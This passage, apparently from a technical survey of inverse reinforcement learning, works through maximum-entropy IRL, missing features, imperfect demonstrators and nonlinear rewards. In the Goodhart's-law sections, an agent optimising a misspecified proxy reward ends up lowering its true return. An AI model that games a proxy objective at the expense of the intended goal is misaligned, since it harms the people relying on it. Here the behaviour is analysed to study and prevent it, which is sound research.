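The sum can include an enormous number of paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end, computing for each state the total weight of all the paths that start there. These totals give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes how often the model visits each state, and these frequencies give its feature totals.

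To keep the sums short, this example allows only the paths of A, B and C, whose weights are 1, exp(w₁) and exp((w₁ + w₂)/2). The expert at (0.25, 0.1) chooses them with probabilities 0.65, 0.15 and 0.2. At w = (0, 0) the model gives each path probability 1/3, so its point is (1/2, 1/6) and the gradient is (−0.25, −0.067). Following the gradient lowers w₁ and w₂ until they settle at about (−1.47, −0.89), where the model's probabilities equal the expert's. The expert's point is inside the triangle, so under the assumption of perfect optimality only w = 0 would explain it. The maximum-entropy model instead describes someone who prefers position 0 but often moves anyway.

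If μE is an interior point, the weights are finite. For any direction u, some path has features f with u·f > u·μE. As t grows, log Z(tu) therefore grows faster than tu·μE, and the log-probability falls without limit. Since the log-probability is concave and falls this way in every direction, it reaches its maximum at a finite w.

This argument fails on the boundary. To match (0.75, 0.25), the model must give A zero probability, which no finite w can do. With w = (t, t), B and C are equally likely and A has probability 1/(1 + 2eᵗ), which is 15.5% at t = 1 and 0.3% at t = 5. As the match improves, the weights grow without limit in the direction (1, 1), which is also the direction of the normal cone. In practice, a penalty on large weights keeps them finite. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values is equivalent to requiring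 the features to match only within a tolerance. A tolerance makes sense when μE is an estimate.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their model of Pittsburgh's roads has over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. The 22 features count things like miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Destinations differ between trips, but the weights are the same for all of them. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, cyclic or noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. On the 7,403 remaining trips, each model predicted a route from the start and destination:

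| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy's gain over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but only about one or two percentage points. The difference is clearer in the average log-probability of an actual route, which was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-by-action model. A typical route was therefore nearly three times as likely under maximum entropy.

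In the action-by-action model, the driver chooses each turn with a probability that depends on the best route available after it. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The driver picks each first road half the time, so the route that doesn't share its first road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. These probabilities change on the return trip because the roads branch differently. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

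To speed up the computation, the researchers considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes, so the test doesn't show how well the model would have done with all possible routes.

Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to use many recordings of people of unknown skill alongside a few from an expert. They penalize weights that give similar runs very different returns, and report better performance than the original method on a simulated highway and two grid problems. How much the extra recordings help depends on the similarity measure and on whether some of these people act like the expert.

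### When transitions are random

The exponential formula is exact when the agent controls which path it takes. When transitions are random, chance also affects the path, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies exp(w·f(ζ)) by the probability of the transitions along the path. They assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a road network but not in general.

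Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1. But the approximation gives the certain action a weight of e ≈ 2.72 and the gamble (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 61% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by five raises this to 99%. The model treats the agent as if it could partly control the outcome of the gamble, so an observer who uses it may infer the wrong reward weights for a cautious expert.

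Later work by Ziebart and others, from 2010, corrects this with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define the resulting "soft-optimal" expert as one who maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ( R(s_t, a_t) − λ log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

The second term rewards unpredictability, and λ sets its weight. The expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected value, including later rewards for unpredictability. The average over random outcomes now comes before the exponential. The certain reward and the gamble have the same Q, so the expert picks each with probability 1/2. The gradient is still the expert's features minus the model's.

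### Keeping all the rewards

Each rule for choosing a single w adds something the expert's behaviour doesn't show, which matters when we use the reward in a new environment. Suppose an expert follows B, and we then plan for a corridor where the agent can't stop at position 1 and must either stay at 0 or go on to 2, as in C. Staying returns 0 and going on returns (w₁ + w₂)/2. Going on is therefore better under some weights in B's cone, such as (1, 0), and worse under others, such as (0.5, −1). Under Ng and Russell's choice with a small penalty, (1, −1), both options return 0.

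Lazzati and Metelli divide the possible responses into three groups. "Best-case" methods take any reward that explains the expert and treat it as the right one. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest regret over all such rewards of bounded size. If each weight in the example lies between −1 and 1, the regret from wrongly staying is at most 1, when w = (1, 1), and the regret from wrongly going on is at most 1/2, when w = (0, −1). The worst-case answer is to go on with probability 2/3, which limits the expected regret to 1/3. In larger problems, this calculation is generally hard, and the result can be overly cautious.

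"On-average" methods minimise the average regret. Since returns are linear in the reward, a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. So we only need to plan once, using the centroid of the set as the weights. For B's cone inside the square, the centroid is (5/9, −2/9). Going on has a return of 1/6 under these weights, so the agent should go on.

The average depends on the prior, which is how likely we consider each reward before seeing the expert. A prior spread evenly over the square favours some behaviours over others. The regions for A, B and C take up 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the square, so this prior makes C less likely than A or B. Lazzati and Metelli show that this bias is general. They construct priors that make every deterministic policy equally likely, along with versions for soft-optimal experts and for the action-by-action model. They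 derive an explicit formula for the centroid in all three cases and estimate it from recordings alone. Treating all policies as equally likely is also an assumption, but it is a reasonable default when we know nothing else about the expert.

With few features, there may be no useful reward that explains the expert. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that the zero reward may be the only linear reward that does. Suppose there is one feature, with weight w, and the agent makes a single choice per episode. In one state the expert chooses an action with feature value 1 over one with value 0, and in another state does the reverse. The first choice requires w ≥ 0 and the second w ≤ 0, so w = 0. A table with a separate reward for each state and action could explain both choices. So a result of zero may mean that the expert is inconsistent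 or that the features are inadequate.

The same paper shows that the number of expert samples needed to learn the whole set grows with the number of states, even when the rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. This is because a reward belongs to the set only if the expert's action is optimal in every state the expert visits, so not having seen the expert's action in one state can change which rewards belong to the set.

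Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of compatibility, the expert's regret under each reward, and accept rewards with small regret. This also helps with estimates near an edge. For the five-state recordings above, no nonzero w explains the estimate exactly, but the regret is only 0.0625 for w = (1, 1), compared with 0.281 for w = (1, 0). If the problem has this linear structure, the number of samples their algorithm uses to estimate a given reward's regret doesn't depend on the number of states.

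### Several imperfect experts

Allowing some regret also lets us learn from demonstrators who are not optimal. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator an upper limit ε on regret. Each limit gives a set of possible rewards, and the true reward must be in every one of these sets. For an optimal demonstrator, with ε = 0, the set is the normal cone restricted to rewards that are nonnegative and sum to 1.

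In the example, let the weights be (p, 1 − p). Suppose one demonstrator follows C and has a regret of at most 0.1. C always returns 1/2 and B returns p, so p can't exceed 0.6. Another demonstrator chooses B with probability 0.8 and A otherwise, and has a regret of at most 0.14, so p is between 0.45 and 0.7. Together, these bounds restrict p to between 0.45 and 0.6. If the true value is 0.55, B is the best policy and neither demonstrator is optimal. But B's regret is at most 0.05 for every p in that range.

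Kim and colleagues prove three main results, all of which assume that the stated limits are correct:

- A new demonstrator never enlarges the set. It strictly shrinks the set if ε is smaller than the share of the demonstrator's visits that go to new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen.
- For any reward left in the set, the regret of the truly optimal policy is at most the distance between its visits and those of some mixture of demonstrators, plus the mixture's average ε. Good demonstrators therefore identify the reward well.
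- The regret can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, as long as they cover enough different mistakes. Every bad candidate reward must push some demonstrator past its limit.

They also construct cases in which the error of maximum entropy and of a method based on rankings of the demonstrators stays fixed, while the bound from the second result becomes as small as we like. Maximum entropy tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

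The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew just one, and a different one each time. The table gives the regret of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
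| Increasingly skilled | Intersecting sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersecting sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

A constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, because every policy is optimal for it. So a low score is informative only if the method avoids such rewards. Kim and colleagues avoid them by choosing from the set the reward that gives the largest difference in return between the average demonstrator and a deliberately poor baseline policy.

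They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. They tested whether the trained model scored a correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. The model trained by intersecting sets did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant score would get. The task is small and synthetic, and its mistakes are known in advance. The limits on real demonstrators' regret may be unknown, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance.

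### Watching the expert in other environments

Watching the same expert in a different environment can also shrink the cone. In the corridor where stopping at 1 is impossible, if the expert who follows B goes on to position 2, then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 and the cone narrows from 135° to 90°. If the expert stays at 0, the cone narrows to 45°.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can determine the reward of every state to any accuracy, apart from scale and an added constant. Their procedure has two stages:

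1. Offer the agent a free choice between pairs of states in which to stay. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is nearly indifferent.

Suppose w = (1, 0.3), so position 1 is best and position 0 is worst. At position 2, with α = 1/2, the lottery is worth 0.5 per step and the agent takes it, so w₂ is at most half of w₁. With α = 3/4, the lottery is worth 0.25 and the agent stays, so w₂ is at least a quarter of w₁. Each experiment halves the remaining range by bringing the agent closer to indifference, which is also what makes the expert on the edge informative. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments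 grows only as log(S/ε) for S states and accuracy ε.

Real experimenters have less control. Someone studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze, but can't make the mouse jump from one corner to another. If the mouse always takes the shortest route to some spot x, we can't tell whether it also likes a spot y along the way. We might find out by using a maze where x is 11 steps away and y is only four. When only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh choose the next one greedily, to remove as much of the set of possible rewards as they can guarantee. They prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy needs to remove almost as much.

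The simulations used 10 × 10 mazes in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. For comparison, Ng and Russell's method was run on one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and ten values of the penalty λ. Even the best combination of maze and λ had an average error of more than 5 in its worst cell, over half the largest reward.

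## What happens when features or weights are wrong

The guarantees for feature matching assume that the features include everything the reward depends on. Designers can easily leave something out, and even with the right features they may optimise for the wrong weights.

### Leaving out a feature

Suppose the learner in the three-position example doesn't know about φ₂, so that the triangle flattens onto a segment with C halfway between A and B. An agent that flips a fair coin at the start to choose between A and B now has exactly the same total as C. (Different behaviours can share a point even when no feature is missing, but then they have the same return.)

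If the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), C is the best policy, with a return of 0.7. A learner that imitates C by mixing A and B gets a return of only 0.3. More recordings or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the learner has already matched every total it can measure.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study how large this loss can get. They describe the learner's view by a matrix M that turns the true features into the ones the learner sees. Here M = (1 0), which keeps φ₁ and drops φ₂. A difference v between two points is invisible to the learner if Mv = 0. For true weights w of length 1, the teaching risk is

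ρ = the maximum of w·v over all v with Mv = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

ρ is the length of the part of w that lies in the invisible directions. It is 0 if the learner observes everything that affects the reward and 1 if it observes nothing that does. In the example, the invisible vectors have the form (0, v₂), so ρ = 0.8.

If the learner matches the expert exactly in its own view, then d = μE − μ(π) is invisible. Dividing d by its length gives an invisible vector of length 1, so the definition of ρ implies that

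|w·μE − w·μ(π)| ≤ ρ‖d‖

For the learner who imitates C by mixing A and B, d = (0, 1/2). The bound is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the difference between 0.7 and 0.3.

A learner usually matches the expert only to within some ε. Haug and colleagues then split d into an invisible part and a part at right angles to it. The invisible part is no longer than the diameter D of the attainable set, so it changes the return by at most ρD. The visible part has length at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which M scales any vector at right angles to the invisible ones. Together,

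|w·μE − w·μ(π)| ≤ ε/σ + ρD

In the example D and σ are both 1, so for an exact match this bound is 0.8, twice the largest possible loss. It is loose because the longest distance in the triangle runs from A to B, and the learner can see that difference. Only distances in the invisible direction matter:

| What the learner sees | Invisible direction | ρ | Longest invisible distance | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
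| φ₁ only | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| φ₂ only | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The sum φ₁ + φ₂ | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.1 |

The sum works well because the two true weights are nearly equal. The first two rows show that a lower teaching risk doesn't always mean a smaller worst case. A learner who sees only φ₂ can't distinguish A from B, whose returns differ by 0.6. But if the expert follows C, φ₂ alone is enough, because no other point in the triangle has a second total of 1/2.

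When the learner is missing a feature, the best policy may be the wrong one to demonstrate. In an example from Haug and colleagues, an agent starts in a random cell of a row of five and must move left or right at every step. The rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell, which has zero weight, so ρ = 1. The best policy goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image at the left end has the same middle-cell total, so the learner may pick that instead and get exactly the opposite return. A teacher who goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4 takes less risk, because the only other deterministic policy with the same middle-cell total alternates between cells 3 and 2, which is much less harmful than staying at the left end.

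A teacher can also reduce the teaching risk by adding a feature to the learner's view, such as by installing another sensor on a car. Haug and colleagues tested this on 20 × 20 grids with 100 features, with learners that used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Learners with random views performed more consistently as their teaching risk fell, but many with a high risk still did well, especially when γ was large, because with little discounting a learner only has to find some rewarding cell eventually.

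The teacher then chose from 70 random features. Choosing the feature that lowered ρ the most worked much better than choosing at random. A rule that simulated the learner with every candidate feature did slightly better, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

### Does the best policy still look optimal?

Haug and colleagues also state that whenever ρ is above zero, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal for every nonzero reward on the learner's features. In the example, no nonzero weight on φ₁ makes C optimal.

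However, the proof assumes that the attainable set has a smooth boundary, whereas in a finite problem the set is a polytope. For example, B is optimal when w = (1, 0.5), and rescaling w to length 1 gives ρ = 0.447. But B also has the highest total of φ₁, so a learner that uses only φ₁ and gives it a positive weight still ranks B highest.

On a smooth boundary, each point is optimal for only one weight direction, and hiding part of w changes that direction. A corner is optimal for every direction in its normal cone, and B's cone includes (1, 0). In general, a policy can still look optimal if its normal cone contains a nonzero weight vector perpendicular to every invisible direction. The cones of A and B contain such a vector, but C's does not.

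A related theorem in the same paper holds without the smooth boundary. For some reward of unit length on the learner's features, the truly optimal policy has a regret of at most ρD‖M‖/√(1−ρ²), where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M scales any vector. When ρ is small, the truly optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal for at least one reward the learner can express.

### The rocket that dashes or never docks

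In *Goal completion*, Stuart Armstrong gives another example. A rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from a space station, and has to stop at the station. Each turn before docking carries a penalty of 1, and each acceleration of +2 or −2 carries a penalty of 10 because it makes the passengers uncomfortable. The expert therefore accelerates by 1 for six turns and brakes by 1 for six turns.

The learner has features for time and docking but none for hard acceleration. With the correct weights on those features, the best plan is a reckless dash that docks after 9 turns, while the expert docks after 12. The dash alone docks too early to match the expert. With the opposite weights, the best plan is never to dock. The discounted time at the station is γ¹²/(1−γ) for the expert, γ⁹/(1−γ) for the dash and zero for a rocket that never docks. A learner that dashes with probability γ³ and otherwise never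 docks therefore matches the expert on every feature it has.

With γ = 0.99, this rocket dashes 97% of the time and drifts forever in the other 3%. Its expected discounted cost is at least 85, compared with about 11 for the expert.

Richer demonstrations don't fix the problem. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that gives the rocket a random position and velocity on the first turn, so the expert has to show what to do from many different states. Even then, a mixture of dashing and never docking can match the known totals.

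He proposes that the learner guess the missing feature:

1. Start with a fairly short list of plausible features, perhaps ordered by how likely they are.
2. Find a policy or mixture that matches the expert on the known features.
3. Rank the candidates by how well they separate this policy's actions from the expert's.
4. Add the best candidate, run the IRL algorithm again, and repeat until the learner behaves like the expert.

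In the rocket example, adding the feature "accelerates by 2 in either direction" solves the problem in the first round. If the learner first guesses "accelerates by +2", it still brakes too hard, and a second round adds the feature for −2. The short list of candidate features is essential because someone can always construct a feature that perfectly separates any two behaviours but may be useless elsewhere. Armstrong suggests that the learner could also ask people whether a candidate feature makes sense.

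The method can't recover weights that the demonstrations don't reveal. In a fuller version of the example, accelerations of ±3 kill some passengers and each carry a penalty of 1,000. The expert never accelerates by 2 or 3, so the learner can infer that both are bad but not which is worse. Armstrong only sketches the proposal and reports no experiments.

### Small errors in the reward

Often the features describe the reward well but not perfectly. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where the residual e(s) never exceeds η in size. The residual at step t changes the return by at most γᵗη, so a policy's true return differs from w·μ(π) by at most η/(1−γ). This error can affect both the expert's return and the learner's, so a learner whose point is within ε of the expert's loses at most

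ε + 2η/(1−γ)

when w has length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng call this a "graceful degradation" and say that the extra loss is proportional to η, without giving the horizon factor 1/(1−γ). Syed and Schapire include the full term 2η/(1−γ) in the guarantee for their game. They call the smallest η that any allowed w can achieve the representation error.

With γ = 0.99, the extra loss can be up to 200η. The largest possible return, 1/(1−γ), also grows with the horizon, so the extra loss is at most a fraction 2η of it for any γ. For example, an error of 0.01 per step adds a loss of at most 2% of the largest possible return.

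This bound is useful only if the residual is small in every state. When the learner lacks φ₂ and the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), the residual is 0.8 at position 2. The bound on the extra loss is then 3.2, although no policy in the example returns more than 0.7. The teaching risk gives a much tighter bound here because it depends on the direction of the error.

### Wrong weights

Even with the right features, the weights may be wrong. A designer may have guessed them, or an IRL method may have inferred them from a poor model of the expert, for example by treating careless choices as deliberate. In his thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to faulty conclusions about the reward.

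Call the wrong weights ŵ, and let μ̂ be the best point for ŵ and μ* the best point for the true weights w. The regret of following ŵ is

w·(μ* − μ̂) = (w − ŵ)·(μ* − μ̂) + ŵ·(μ* − μ̂) ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ D

because ŵ·(μ* − μ̂) can't be positive. A small error in the weights therefore has a small cost, even if it changes the policy completely. With true weights (1, 1.1), an agent that uses (1, 0.9) follows B instead of C and gets 1 instead of 1.05. If the true and wrong weights are both inside the same normal cone, the error costs nothing.

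With larger errors, an agent can do worse on the true reward as it gets better at optimising the wrong one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens on a polytope whose coordinates are the discounted visits to each state and action. The argument also works with feature expectations.

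Suppose the designer's proxy weights are (1, 0.9) and the true weights are (0.2, 1). The agent starts from A and follows steepest ascent, so it always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest without leaving the triangle:

| Stage | Point | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the side from B to C | (0.526, 0.474) | 0.953 | 0.579 |
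| End at B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |

At first the agent moves in the direction of the proxy weights. This also raises the true return, because the angle between the proxy and the true weights is about 37°, which is below 90°. At the far side the agent has to turn towards either B or C, and from there it loses a unit of φ₂ for every unit of φ₁ it gains. The proxy puts slightly more weight on φ₁ than on φ₂, so the agent turns towards B, but the true reward puts five times as much weight on φ₂ as on φ₁. The last stretch raises the proxy return by 5% and cuts the true return by almost two thirds.

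In larger problems, the path can reach many sides, and the agent changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never rises along the path. The agent's direction therefore moves further from the proxy's, which makes the true return more likely to fall later in training. The true return need not fall, since the new direction may still increase it.

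To estimate how often such falls happen, they generated grids, random MDPs with up to 512 states and branching trees, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then varied how strongly the agent optimised each proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

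### Stopping before the fall

A designer who can bound the angle θ between the proxy and the true weights can stop in time. Suppose the next move has direction d and makes an angle α with the proxy weights ŵ. Some weight vector within θ of the proxy makes an angle of α + θ with d. If α + θ is more than 90°, the move would lower the return under those weights. This happens when cos α < sin θ, so the designer should stop when

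(proxy gain from the move) / (distance moved) < ‖ŵ‖ sin θ

In the example, θ is 36.7° and sin θ is 0.6. On the first stretch, cos α is 1, which is greater than sin θ, so the agent continues. On the second, cos α falls to 0.05, so the agent stops at the far side with a true return of 0.579. A designer could safely let the agent continue to B only if they knew the true weights were within about 3° of the proxy.

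The rule protects against the worst case, so it can stop too early. If the true weights were (1, 0.1), also within 36.7° of the proxy, stopping at the side would return 0.574, whereas B returns 1. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires the occupancy measure of each policy, which is hard to estimate in large problems. The guarantee does not hold if the true angle is larger than θ.

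The rule finds the best stopping point along one path. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the policy with the best worst case over the whole set. In terms of feature expectations, it splits μ into a part of length μ∥ along the proxy weights and a part of length μ⊥ at right angles to them, and maximises

μ∥ − μ⊥ tan θ

In the example, this leads to the same point on the far side of the triangle.

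A commenter on a blog post that introduced the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, called drawing reward functions at random "an extremely dubious assumption". In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, whereas a designer's proxy is presumably related to the goal. The experiment mixes the two rewards to get a range of angles, but nobody knows which angles are typical of real proxies. The 19.3% is therefore better read as evidence that the effect is common in small random problems than as an estimate of how common it is with rewards people write. The same commenter also doubted that training a language model with reinforcement learning resembles steepest ascent on the polytope.

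John Wentworth, another commenter, argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is close to the truth everywhere, optimising it can't lose much value, as the residual bound above shows. The well-known failures happen when behaviour changes to a kind for which the proxy no longer works at all. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes.

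The three-position example has the same problem. A designer who has only watched agents follow A or B has no evidence about the weight on φ₂. The proxy may fit the data perfectly and still be far from the true weights, so the designer can't get a reliable θ this way. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper's angle treats all states and actions equally, so rewards that look similar on current behaviour can still be far apart in angle. The author considers the results most useful for training methods that keep checking the reward as the policy changes.

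### Teaching a robot the missing feature

One can supply the missing feature instead of limiting the damage. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes how a person can teach features to a robot separately from the reward. To teach the feature "close to the laptop", the person moves the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance. The movement produces a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the feature's value steadily decreases.

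A neural network learns the feature from pairs of states. For states s and s′ on the same trace, with s earlier, the training raises the probability

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

that s has the higher value. A trace of 100 states gives 4,950 such pairs, so the person only needs to provide a few traces. A second part of the training pushes all the starting states towards the same high value and all the final states towards the same low value.

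The robot then learns a weighted sum of these features with maximum entropy IRL. The geometry stays the same, except that each new feature adds a dimension. With φ₂ added back in the three-position example, C and the mixture of A and B are again 1/2 apart.

The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably correcting something that the robot's features don't capture. The robot then asks for traces of a new feature. This serves the same purpose as step 3 of Armstrong's proposal, except that a person supplies the feature instead of the robot guessing it.

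In tests on a robot arm with seven joints, the method learned features close to the intended ones. When the robot already knew some of the features, learning the missing one gave a reward that generalised better than one from a neural network trained directly on the raw state. When people taught all the features from scratch, the method usually still did better, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

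### Nonlinear rewards

Another response is to keep the given features but allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of them. This helps when the features contain enough information to determine the reward, but the reward is not a weighted sum of them. For example, a reward of 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere can be computed from the position x but is not a multiple of x.

A more powerful function of the features doesn't help when the features lack the necessary information. If the learner has only φ₁, any function of φ₁ gives positions 0 and 2 the same reward, because φ₁ is 0 at both. Bobu and colleagues also point out that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function that combines them.

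Any reward on states and actions is linear in the occupancy measure, so the polytope of occupancy measures, its deterministic corners and the linear program still apply. But the n feature totals may no longer determine the return. For example, with x as the feature, B has a total of 1. A mixture that chooses C with probability 2/3 and A otherwise also has a total of 1, because C has a total of 1.5 and A has a total of 0. Under the reward that peaks at position 1, B returns 1 and the mixture returns only 1/3, so matching the total of x does not guarantee a good return.

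Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that assigns similar rewards to states with similar features. The method learns how much each feature should count towards similarity, and it learns the reward at a limited set of reference points x₁, …, x_m, often the feature values of states in the demonstrations. The reward everywhere else is then

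R(s) = c₁k(φ(s), x₁) + … + c_m k(φ(s), x_m)

where k measures similarity and the method computes the coefficients c from the learned rewards. This is again a weighted sum, with one new feature for each reference point. While k stays fixed, the familiar geometry applies in m dimensions. Whenever the method changes the relevance of a feature, all the policies' points move.

In one test, a driver on a simulated highway had to go fast but slow down near police cars. The Gaussian process learned to penalise speeding near the police. Linear maximum entropy IRL and an earlier method that constructs its own features did not capture this relationship accurately. The Gaussian process also did better on grids with coloured objects, where irrelevant colours affected it less than they did the older methods.

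When the reward is a neural network, or otherwise depends nonlinearly on its parameters θ, the gradient for maximum entropy IRL is the difference between the expert's and the model's expected totals of ∇R, the derivative of the reward with respect to θ. ∇R effectively replaces the fixed feature map of the linear case, but it changes after every update. The likelihood is also no longer guaranteed to be concave, so training may stop at a local maximum.

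### Rewards based on distance

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewards that depend on how far a state's features are from a learned ideal point θ. Here the distance is between a single state's features and θ, not between two policies' feature totals. In ordinary Euclidean space, the reward is

R(s) = −½‖φ(s) − θ‖² = θ·φ(s) − ½‖φ(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖²

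The last term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect the ranking of policies in the usual discounted problem. The middle term is one additional feature, ‖φ(s)‖², with its weight fixed at −½. The Euclidean version is therefore still linear, in n + 1 features, and all of the geometry still applies. In the three-position example the additional feature is redundant because ‖φ(s)‖² equals φ₁ + φ₂, so choosing θ amounts to choosing w = θ − (½, ½).

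The hyperbolic version measures the distance d in a curved space, where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius. For curvature −1,

R(s) = −½d², with cosh d = √(1 + ‖φ(s)‖²) √(1 + ‖θ‖²) − θ·φ(s)

The features now interact, so the value of being near one object can depend on the distance to another. In general, no fixed, finite list of feature totals determines the return for every θ, so only the polytope of occupancy measures remains. The gradient still compares the expert with the model, but it multiplies each state's features by d/sinh d. This factor is close to zero for states far from θ, so Rusu and colleagues replace it with d, which means their training doesn't follow the exact gradient of the likelihood.

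The method was tested on a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects. The reward was 1 in cells near objects of two particular colours, −1 in cells near the first colour only, and 0 elsewhere. The features were the distances to the nearest object of each colour. The hyperbolic rewards produced better policies than linear maximum entropy IRL, the Euclidean version or a neural network, both on the original grid and on new layouts. Their advantage persisted as the number of objects increased. The comparison did not include Gaussian processes, even though the benchmark comes from the paper by Levine and colleagues that used them for IRL.

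The second test used the paths of visitors in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. A hyperbolic reward with curvature −4 predicted both the paths and their end points best, and it used 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for the neural network. But there were only 26 paths, with 18 used for training and four for the final test, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

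Rusu and colleagues then checked whether the interactions in the fitted reward reflected real behaviour. For each pair of exhibits, they compared the strength of the interaction with how strongly visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. The correlation was 0.52 (statistically significant) for the hyperbolic reward with curvature −4 and 0.21 (not significant) for the neural network. They also report correlations near zero for the linear and Euclidean rewards, but those are probably rounding error, because both rewards add up separate contributions from each feature and so have no interactions.
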